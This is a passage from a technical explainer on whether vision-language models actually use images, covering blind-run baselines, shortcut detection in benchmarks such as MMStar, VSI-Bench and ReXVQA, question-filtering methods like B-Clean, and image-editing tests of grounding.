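In both modes, the model has only the question and what it learned in training. Whatever causes the drop, a correct answer in mirage mode shows that this information can be enough. An evaluator who uses only guess mode may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

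### Signals inside two open models

If models sometimes answer from an imagined image, that might leave traces in their internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing its input. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They had another model rephrase each question four times and collected replies to every version with and without the image. They labeled a reply given with the image mirage-like if the reply without it had the same answer and similar wording, and non-mirage-like if the reply without it expressed uncertainty or said that the question needed an image.

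They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the activations recorded with the image present. The training examples came in pairs about the same image, with nearly the same question but opposite labels, so that the topic would not predict the label. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the words of the replies. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
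|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, from activations | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis, from the words | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen, from activations | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, from the words | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

The activations predicted the label better than the words did in every case, though sometimes only slightly, and the test sets had at most 100 examples. A probe trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. The labels depend on how much the two replies differ, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

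Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, textual biases, the model answers from the question without engaging with the image. In the second, spurious images, it builds a false internal picture and answers from that. They think the second kind is more common on VQA-RAD, where the questions are short and contain few clues. Ovis was more confident in the correct answer on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA when given the full question than when asked only "What is the answer?", but it was less confident on VQA-RAD.

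The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. When they trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not, accuracy stayed at about 58% to 61%. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that says "yes" with and without an X-ray may have examined the X-ray and reached the same conclusion. The study also did not compare mirage mode with guess mode, so its results cannot explain why GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

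### Questions that gain nothing from the image

Pairing the two runs shows which questions the models answer equally well without the image, but some of these matches are coincidences. Suppose a model is right on a share F of questions with images and a share B without, and the two results are unrelated. It will be right both times or wrong both times on a share

FB + (1 − F)(1 − B)

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 55.4% on MMStar with the images and 26.1% without them, so its blind score is 47% of its full score. By that measure, the image would seem not to help on nearly half of the questions, even if every correct blind answer were a lucky guess.

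Degtiarev and colleagues averaged the results of three models, which makes coincidences less common but does not eliminate them. On 303 of MMStar's 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image. To estimate how many of these matches were coincidences, the researchers used a permutation null, which is the result to expect if the two runs have no question-by-question connection:

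1. Keep the results with images in place.
2. Shuffle the blind results among the questions, moving all three models' results for a question together. Each model's overall accuracy stays the same, and so does the tendency of the models to be right or wrong together.
3. Count the questions on which the average accuracies now match.
4. Repeat this 999 times and average the counts.

The average across the shuffles was 17.0%, which leaves an excess of 3.2 percentage points. None of the 999 shuffles produced as many matches as the real data, so the p-value is 1 in 1,000, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. Leaving out one model at a time changed the raw share from 20.2% to as much as 34.4%, but the excess stayed between 3.2 and 7.7 points.

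The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and math (6.6), where general knowledge could plausibly replace the image. There was none in coarse perception, which covers the overall content of an image.

Coincidence would produce most of the raw 20.2%, as expected for a benchmark whose developers selected questions that need the image. Neither the 20.2% nor the 3.2% excess can be read as the share of MMStar that models can answer from the text. Questions that are too hard for the models, or that have a wrong label, tend to be failures in both runs, so they can add to the excess. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and right both times on only 26. Refusals also affect the count, especially for gpt-5-nano.

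The method has not worked on yes/no questions. Degtiarev and colleagues ranked the questions in HallusionBench by how much the image improved accuracy, but the ranking was no better than chance at identifying the questions the benchmark's designers had written to depend on the image.

### From the test to the model

A high score without the images means that a good result on the test doesn't show that a model sees well, since a model could get much of that result without seeing anything. The model may still use the images when it has them, just as a person who knows that bananas are usually yellow can answer a question about a banana's color without looking, but may look anyway.

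GPT-5.1 got 76.0% of MMMU-Pro questions right with images and 47.9% without them, so it got at least 28% of the questions right only with the image. That share could be as high as 52% if it also got some questions right only without the image. It may also have used the image in the normal run on questions it answered correctly both times. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that images contributed only the remaining 20 to 30 percent of performance. That figure is how much the models' scores fell without images, and the models may have used images on more questions than that.

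Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim models never use images, and in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi calls the models "very good at interpreting images." The study does not support the broader conclusion Marcus draws from it in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, that today's models cannot understand the visual world and that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal rebuttal of the study.

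There is still a reason to suspect that models trained on such questions use images less than they should. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the best possible model that ignores the image has an average penalty only slightly higher than the best model overall if the question nearly determines the answer. The gap is

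H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the model also has the image V. Suppose an image always settles a question with two possible answers. If both answers are equally likely from the text, looking at the image saves one bit. If the text makes one answer 90% likely, it saves 0.47 bits. The incentive to look is weaker in the second case, but it does not disappear, and the theory does not say how much any particular model looks.

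The need for the image also varies greatly within a test. Ahmed and colleagues compared accuracy with and without images in ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. The image improved accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. Evaluators should therefore report scores without images for each type of question, because a good average can hide a category that hardly needs the image.

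A low blind score is more reassuring, unless it is low because the model refused to answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost 34 to 61 points on a new benchmark's basic questions when the images were removed, so they could not have earned most of their scores from the text. Another model might still find clues in the text that these models missed, as a small text-only model did after training on questions about chest X-rays. A model that needs the image may also be relying on the wrong part of it.

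A low score without images also doesn't show that a model's latest training improved its visual perception. Ye and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with diagrams and another without them, then tested both versions with and without diagrams. The original model scored 17.5% with diagrams and 6.8% without.

| Gain over the original model | Tested with diagrams | Tested without diagrams |
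|---|---|---|
| Trained with diagrams | 23.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Trained without diagrams | 13.7 points | 4.4 points |

The model trained without diagrams improved more than half as much as the one trained with them, and most of its gain also disappeared when it was tested without images. It had learned to use diagrams better without seeing any during that training. Cleaner answer formatting is not the main reason, because the pattern was about the same on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. If a model's score rises after training and then collapses without images, a developer can conclude that the model needs the images, but not that the training improved its vision.

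## Finding and removing questions that text can answer

A blind run shows how many questions a model can answer without the images, but not how it answers them. The model may know the answer from its training, or it may have learned a pattern in the test's questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the first a knowledge-based shortcut and the second a statistical shortcut in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

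A model that knows the usual size of refrigerators can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without a picture, whatever test the question comes from. A statistical shortcut, such as guessing the most common answer, works only on one test or on tests built the same way. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. CV-Bench, which asks about positions and distances in images, includes questions about which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one.

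A question can also contain its own answer or leak into training data. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMStar, quotes a benchmark question that asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle". It also reports that some VLMs, tested without images, score higher than the language models they are built on, which it treats as a sign of leakage. Sphinx-X-MoE, for example, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its language model scored 25.7%. But the language model scored 35.1% when it was first given two example questions, which reduces refusals and badly formatted answers. About half of the 17.9-point gap may therefore not be due to leaked questions.

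### The Test-set Stress-Test

An ordinary blind run can miss statistical shortcuts, because a model that has never seen the test's patterns cannot exploit them. Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure how much a model could learn from those patterns:

1. Divide the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Train Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot process images, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
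3. Score it on the fifth fold.
4. Repeat this with each of the other folds held out, so that every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Average the scores and subtract what the same model scored before training.

The model never trains on the questions it is tested on, so it can't memorize their answers, and any gain has to come from something the questions have in common. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. On questions with numerical answers, the score depends on how close the model's number is to the correct answer.

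| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Training raised scores most on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions are generated from templates. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored 25.5, about the same as on MMStar, so an ordinary blind run would have flagged neither test. Training then added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

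MMMU shows the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without images, but training Qwen2-7B on the test's text barely raised its score. Most of the correct answers given without images therefore probably come from knowledge. This evidence is not conclusive, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and training did raise Qwen2-7B's score by 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities.

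Developers train their models on data made in the same way as the test, though not normally on the test answers themselves. Brown and colleagues trained a VLM, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions they generated from VSI-Bench's templates and videos of other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had become much better at judging space.

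The method can also help designers repair a test. VSI-Bench includes questions about the length of objects in centimeters. Its dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can answer from the word "dishwasher" alone. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, which makes them much harder to guess. A designer could drop the dishwasher questions or look for objects whose sizes vary more.

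### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' written reports, without seeing the X-rays. Three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, answered questions on 200 cases. The best resident scored 77.27%, and MedGemma, a medical VLM, scored 83.84%. Pal and colleagues described this as the first time AI had consistently exceeded experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

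Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model released about nine months before the benchmark, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it did better than all the frontier VLMs in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

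The text of ReXVQA's questions and options must therefore contain enough clues for a very high score. GPT-4o invented the wrong options and may have given clues by wording them differently from the right ones. A model might also answer some questions by knowing which findings are rare, since more than a third of the questions test whether it recognizes that a finding is absent.

A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays, and outscoring doctors on it doesn't show that a model reads X-rays better than they do. But the text-only model's score doesn't show that the VLMs failed to use the images. That model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it may have learned patterns that the VLMs hadn't, and a VLM that had learned them could still have used the image. The comparison with doctors is imprecise, because with 200 cases the 95% confidence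 interval for the best resident's score runs from roughly 71% to 83%. The residents also had no comparable practice with the test's wording.

### Filtering questions before release

MMStar's developers gave candidate questions from existing benchmarks to eight text-only language models and discarded any that more than two of them answered correctly. People then selected the final 1,500 from the remaining questions. Among the source benchmarks, 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, the set of science diagrams, were answered correctly by at least six of the eight models.

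To build *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) filtered MMMU with four text-only models, each of which tried every question ten times. They discarded any question that at least three models each answered correctly more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts working with GPT-4o increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. The experts also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

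MMStar's rule discards far more questions because of lucky guesses than MMMU-Pro's does. If eight models guess independently on a four-option question, at least three of them will be right 32% of the time, so MMStar's rule would discard about a third of a test that contained no text clues at all. Under MMMU-Pro's rule, a model that guesses afresh each time gets more than five out of ten right only 2% of the time, and three out of four models almost never do. Even if each model repeated the same guess ten times, the rule would discard only about 5% of the questions. MMStar's stricter rule does little harm when there are plenty of candidate questions, but it would be wasteful on a small test.

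Adding options also makes guessing harder. GPT-4o scored 64.7% on MMMU-Pro's questions with four options and 54.0% with ten. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, the lower odds of guessing correctly would have reduced its score to about 59%. Its score fell five points further, which suggests that some of the new wrong options were more tempting than the old ones.

A filter removes only the questions that its models can answer without images, and newer models may be able to answer more. Yue and colleagues filtered with language models from 2024. GPT-5.1 later answered nearly half of the questions in the four-option version correctly without images.

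Which questions a filtering model removes also depends on its instructions. *MemLens* (2026), which tests memory for long conversations that contain images, uses a language model to reject questions that the text can answer. The instructions count a question as answerable only if the text explicitly contains the answer, even when an educated guess is possible. This filter can catch questions whose answers appear in the text, but not those a model could guess correctly, so it does not guarantee, as the paper claims, that a strong text-only model cannot solve the benchmark.

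### Pruning a finished test

Brown and colleagues also tried removing questions from existing tests. Their automatic method, Iterative Bias Pruning, removes the questions on which a text-only model scores highest. It then retrains and retests the model before removing more, because each removal changes which remaining answers are predictable.

Removing questions can change a model's scores for reasons unrelated to text clues, so Brown and colleagues compared each pruned test with versions with the same number of questions removed at random. They measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the images or video. If pruning removes the questions that text can answer, it should widen this gap more than random removal does.

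Hand-written filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench (54.0%). The table shows the results for the LLaVA-Video-7B model trained on similar questions.

| | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After the hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing 54% of the questions at random left the average gap at 12.4, so the increase to 16.7 depended on which questions the filters removed. The automatic method reached gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 when it removed the same share of questions within each question type. The original LLaVA-Video-7B, which had not trained on similar questions, had almost the same gap before and after the hand-written filters, probably because it had not learned the patterns they removed.

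On MMMU, removing the 100 questions that the stress test flagged most strongly raised another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Random removals produced gaps between 4.6 and 8.8 points, so the targeted removal did no better than chance. One would expect this if text-only success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge.

Pruning can also change what a test measures. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the shorter test as a separate benchmark, not a replacement. The ranking of questions also depends on the text-only model. When they replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions were the same.

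### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a more drastic repair, B-Clean. Each model being compared takes the test without images, and B-Clean removes every question that any of them answers correctly. It then compares the models' scores on the remaining questions, this time with images. The researchers applied B-Clean to three benchmarks.

| | Questions removed | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
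|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3% | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3% | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 77.0% | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. They were then only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to tell which model was better. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

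Much of the removal would have happened even on a perfect test. If m models guess at random, each with a probability c of being right, the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly is

1 − (1 − c)ᵐ

Three models guessing at random would remove 49% of the questions on a test with five options, such as MedXpertQA-MM or MicroVQA, and 58% on a test with four, such as the version of MMMU-Pro that the researchers used. The actual rates were well above this, at 74% to 77%, so the text clearly helped the models. But lucky guesses remove some questions too, so the percentage removed is not the percentage that the text gives away. It also grows with each model added, so ten random guessers would remove 89% of a five-option test.

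Removing lucky guesses can also lower scores on the cleaned test. Suppose a five-option test contains no text clues, and a model can answer 60% of the questions by looking at the images. It guesses on the other 40% and gets a fifth of those right, so it scores 68%. If it makes fresh guesses when it gets the images back, it will still score about 68% on the cleaned test. But if it repeats its blind guess whenever the image doesn't help, it will score 60%, because B-Clean removed every question that it had guessed correctly without the image. A model that repeated its blind guesses and could not use the images at all would score 0%, instead of the 20% expected by chance.

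This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, below the chance level of 20%. Luck is another possibility, since 15.4% is 37 out of 240 questions, and a random guesser would do that badly about one time in 20. Models often repeat the answers they gave without the image, at least on questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-option questions about unusual scenes, for which the obvious answer is wrong. Of the questions GPT-5.5 got wrong without the image, it still got 30% wrong with the image. It gave the same wrong answer as before on 26%, so about 87% of its remaining errors were repeats.

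The questions that survive B-Clean are also unusually hard. The published figures for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA make this clear:

- It answered about 717 of the 1,042 questions correctly with the images.
- About 56 of those were among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept, so B-Clean removed the other 661.
- It had answered only 335 questions correctly without the images, so at least 326 of the 661 were questions that it got right with the images and wrong without them.

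B-Clean removed those 326 questions because another model had answered them blind, but this also removed most of the evidence that Gemini-3-Pro benefited from the images. Among the questions Gemini-3-Pro had failed blind, it answered at least 70% of the removed ones correctly with the images, compared with 23% of the remaining ones. Some of the 326 may have been answerable from the text, and Gemini-3-Pro may have declined them or guessed badly in the blind run. Even so, the 23% does not estimate how well it answers microscopy questions that require an image.

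Removing questions that models answer correctly from the text alone can raise the share of wrong labels in a test, because models are less likely to give the marked answer when it is wrong. If a test of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong labels, and filtering leaves 230 questions including all 50 of those, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 22%.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are not absolute measures and should not be compared directly with the scores of models left out of the cleaning. They recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part. Even that comparison may favor a model that declines to answer when the image is missing. Because such a model rarely guesses without the image, few questions are removed on its account, and it can still guess correctly on the cleaned test. A model that always answers may repeat the wrong guesses it made without the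 image, since the questions it guessed correctly have been removed.

Ma and colleagues avoid one of these problems by filtering separately for each model. They drop only the questions that the model answered without seeing the image: 39 of 4,500 for GPT-5.5 and 381 for the smallest model they tested. Adding a model to the comparison then leaves the other models' scores unchanged, though each model is scored on a slightly different set of questions.

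### Diagnosing individual questions

Several research groups in 2026 tried to work out what each question requires instead of only deciding whether to delete it. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, adapted a statistical method from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

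P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Uebayashi and colleagues gave models each question in four forms: complete, without the image, without the question text, and without either. They then split ability and difficulty into parts for the image, the text and the combination of the two. The combined part applies only when the model has both, so it indicates how much a question depends on using them together.

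To test the method, the researchers mixed questions from three benchmarks with an equal number of bad ones, made by swapping images or text between questions. A selection one-tenth the size of the original benchmark reproduced the ranking of 24 models almost exactly. This shows that the method can recognize scrambled questions and shorten a test. It is weaker evidence that the method finds subtle text clues, because the ranking it reproduced came from the original questions, which may contain such clues.

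Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, checked this kind of diagnosis against human answers to 3,000 questions. Five people tried each question with only the text and options, and five with only the image and options. The researchers used the results to sort the questions by whether people could answer them from the image alone, from the text alone, from either, or only from both together. In one example, the question is which object has a green blanket on its back, and the options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. People can choose the horse from the text alone, or from the image alone because horses dominate the picture.

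The researchers' own method, which combines models' answers with an estimate of the information in the image and text, put 61% of the questions in the same group as people did, compared with 56% for Uebayashi and colleagues' method and 25% for random assignment. People also disagreed with each other on some questions. Both methods are therefore better for choosing questions for people to review than for deleting questions automatically.

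Judging whether a question needs its image also cannot replace running the model without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label whether questions from VQA-RAD, the benchmark of medical scans, required the image. It labeled 98% of the cases in which a model had given much the same answer with and without the scan as requiring it.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) used blind answers and human review in *ASTERISM* to audit 32,688 questions that each come with several images. They first removed a question only if four models all answered it correctly from a single image, however the options were ordered. Reordering the options moves the correct answer, so a model that always picks option B cannot pass this check. Two stronger models then answered each remaining question from the text alone and again with all the images, and a person settled their disagreements. In a sample, the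 audit's verdicts matched human reviewers' 82.6% of the time, about as often as two reviewers agreed with each other.

The audit and the filter found that only 3.0% of the questions could be answered from the text alone, but another 21.2% could be answered with a single image. A standard blind run would miss the second group because those questions do require an image, though not all of the images supplied. Cho and colleagues also added 1,406 questions, mostly to replace flawed ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote them for existing sets of images, and each answer option combines details from different images. Reviewers judged that 98% of the rewritten questions needed more than one image.

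## Changing the image to see whether the answer follows

A model's answer can depend on the image without depending on the part that matters. Suppose a user sends the photo app a picture of a dinner table and asks whether there is a fork on it. A model that says "yes" because it sees plates and a tablecloth will do badly in a blind run, where it doesn't get the image, but it will also say "yes" when the table has no fork. Grounding means that an answer depends on the relevant content of the image. To test it, an evaluator changes that content, keeps the question the same, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

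Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tried several such image changes on seven open models, mainly with 300 questions from POPE. When they replaced each photo with a black image, six of the models scored 50% or 51%, about chance level, and the seventh scored 57%. By the standard of a blind run, models clearly need the photos to do well on POPE.

### Covering most of the picture

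Lan and colleagues then randomly deleted visual tokens before they reached the language model. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Two other models scored slightly higher with a quarter of their tokens deleted than with none deleted.

This result can be explained without supposing that the models hardly need to see the photo. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still describe the missing parts. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their measurements support it. In the encoder's last layers, tokens from different regions of an image were almost as similar to one another as tokens from the same region. Random deletion also leaves part of nearly every object. An object that covers 20 tokens would lose all of them only about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰).

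Covering part of the photo itself avoids both problems, because the encoder never receives the hidden pixels. When the researchers blacked out the top half and the bottom-left quarter, POPE accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points, several times the loss from deleting the same share of tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 97% to 78%. Token deletion is therefore a poor measure of how much of the picture a model needs.

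Lan and colleagues consider even this loss small, since they expect a model that relies on fine detail to lose accuracy in proportion to the damage. That expectation is too strict. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so "no" stays correct however much of the photo is black. A model that always answers "no" scores 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B started about 47 points above that and lost 19 of them. Tables and people are also large enough to extend into the visible quarter. And if the black area hides an object completely, "no" is a sensible answer, but it counts as wrong because the answer key is still based on the original photo.

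The same problem affects free descriptions. On AMBER, blacking out three quarters of each photo reduced the share of annotated objects that Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned from 47.6% to 36.9% and raised the share of invented objects from 6.8% to 9.8%. If the model guesses a hidden object from the rest of the scene, AMBER counts the guess as correct, so the true increase in unsupported statements is probably larger.

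### Removing or replacing one object

A more precise test changes only the object in the question. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes", used software to locate the object and trace its outline, and altered the photo in three ways:

- *Mask:* they blacked out the object's own pixels.
- *Box:* they blacked out the whole rectangle around the object.
- *Swap:* an image-editing model replaced the object with an unrelated one. After automatic filtering and manual checks, 117 of these photos were usable.

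The table shows how often four of the models said the object was there. For comparison, the last column shows how often they said "yes" when asked about absent objects in unaltered photos, in a run where they could also answer "unknown" but almost never did.

| | Original | Mask | Box | Swap | Absent objects, unaltered photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% | 1% |
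| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% | 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% | 4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" 94% of the time when a mask turned every pixel of the object black. But the mask leaves the object's outline, and a black shape with a giraffe's outline is still recognizable as a giraffe. The box removes the outline, and all seven models answered "yes" less often with the box than with the mask. Some of that drop may come from losing the object's immediate surroundings, which the box also covers.

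A "yes" can be reasonable even with the box, because the rest of the scene is evidence. If a photo shows a baseball fielder with a black rectangle over one hand, most people would guess that the rectangle hides a glove, and nothing in the photo contradicts them. A high "yes" rate may mean that the model is overconfident, but it does not show that the model ignores the visible part of the image.

This objection doesn't apply to the swap, because a different object is visible where the glove was, so the correct answer is "no". Qwen3-VL-8B's "yes" rate fell from 84% with the box to 34% with the swap, so what is in that part of the photo does affect its answer. It was still wrong on about a third of the swapped photos, compared with 1% for absent objects in unaltered photos. LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to most of the swapped photos. With 117 photos, each of these rates has a margin of error of up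 to about nine points, so the test cannot rank the Qwen models reliably.

The surroundings probably explain much of the difference between 34% and 1%. A swapped photo shows a scene that originally contained the object, so the rest of the scene still fits it. The absent objects in POPE's questions are often plausible too, but they seldom fit the scene as well. Some replacements may also have resembled the originals.

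### How support for an answer can weaken unnoticed

A "yes" rate registers a change only when the answer flips. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured the decision margin, using the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

When the margin Δ is positive, "yes" is more likely than "no", and when it is negative, "no" is more likely. For POPE questions about objects that were present, the average margin was 4.56 with the original photo and 2.20 with the mask. If a single photo had these margins, and "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, the mask would lower the odds of "yes" from about 96 to 1 to about 9 to 1, and its probability from 99% to 90%. The answer would be "yes" both times, so accuracy would not change.

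The average margin was 1.14 with the box, 1.05 with the swap and −0.14 with a black image. The mask lowered the margin for 86% of the photos, and by more than one unit for 62%. Hiding an object therefore usually affects the model, even if its answer stays the same. The swap's average was clearly higher than the black image's, which fits the idea that the rest of the scene makes the model more likely to answer "yes". But a weaker margin makes no difference to a user who sees only the word "yes".

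Lan and colleagues draw a less convincing conclusion from another measurement. They asked the model to list likely objects and checked where the object in question ranked among all the words the model might write first. Its median rank was 85th with the original photo and 458th after the swap. They take the original rank of 85th as a sign that the model represents the object only weakly. But a list can begin with only one object, so most objects in a busy photo would rank low however clearly the model recognized them.

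### Scoring two images together

A model that always says "no" would score perfectly on the swap test, because every correct answer is "no". An evaluator can prevent this by pairing each altered image with its original, or with another image that has the opposite answer, and giving credit only if the model answers both correctly.

Suppose a model is asked the same question about two images, and the correct answer is "yes" for image A and "no" for image B. A model that ignores the images and always gives the same answer to the same question gets one right but never both. A model that flips a coin for each image gets both right ½ × ½ = 25% of the time.

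*NaturalBench* (2024) adds a second question with the answers reversed, so each group has four correct answers:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Yes | No |
| Question 2 | No | Yes |

A model that looks at the image but ignores the question also fails this test. Random guessing gets all four answers right (½)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. Some questions offer two options other than "yes" and "no", but they work the same way.

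| | Single answers | One question, both images | All four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

Much of the drop that makes the scores for whole groups look alarming is arithmetic. A model that is right 86.1% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes would get 74% of the pairs and 55% of the groups right, which is almost exactly what o3 did. So o3's group score of 55.1% is not further evidence that it neglects the images.

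The two kinds of score together show how often a model repeats itself. With two possible answers, a model that gets exactly one image in a pair right must have given the same answer to both. If a is its accuracy on single answers and r is the share of pairs it gets right, then

share of pairs with a repeated answer = 2(a − r)

For LLaVA-1.5-13B this is 59%, compared with the 43% expected if its mistakes were unrelated. For o3 it is 25%, compared with an expected 24%. The older model often gave the same answer whatever the picture showed, while o3 shows hardly any such tendency.

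A model that gives the same answer for both images may still be able to tell them apart. *NaturalBench* also forced each model to give different answers to the two images, assigning "yes" to the image that made it relatively more probable. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right this way. LLaVA-1.5-13B's score rose from 38.6% to 86.2%, and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 94.0%. The image usually shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but not always far enough to overcome the model's preference for one answer. Someone with a single photo can't use this method, because it requires a second photo known to have the opposite answer.

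*NaturalBench* uses unedited photos, so bad editing can't explain the errors. It took pairs of similar photos that an image-matching model had confused, used ChatGPT to write questions to distinguish them, and paid people to check the answers. But two real photos differ in many ways, so a model could get both right by relying on something other than the object in question.

*HallusionBench* (2023) offers tighter control. It has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, including charts, posters and optical illusions, and people edited 181 of the images by hand. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) lists a best score of 31.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-4V. Scores can fall below 50%, even on yes/no questions, because a question counts only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image.

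### Familiar things with an unfamiliar count

Vo and colleagues built a test from images of familiar things with something added or removed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. They mostly asked models to count. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged 17% on the altered ones. About 76% of the time, they gave the answer that would have been right for the unaltered image.

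Relying on context is harder to justify here than when a black box covers part of the image, because every leg is visible and the question asks for a count. Context still seems to cause many of the errors. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reduced the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. The encoders were probably not the main problem, since a simple classifier that used only their output was about 95% accurate on the leg-counting images. This agrees with Veikherman and colleagues' finding that models often fail to use evidence they have encoded.

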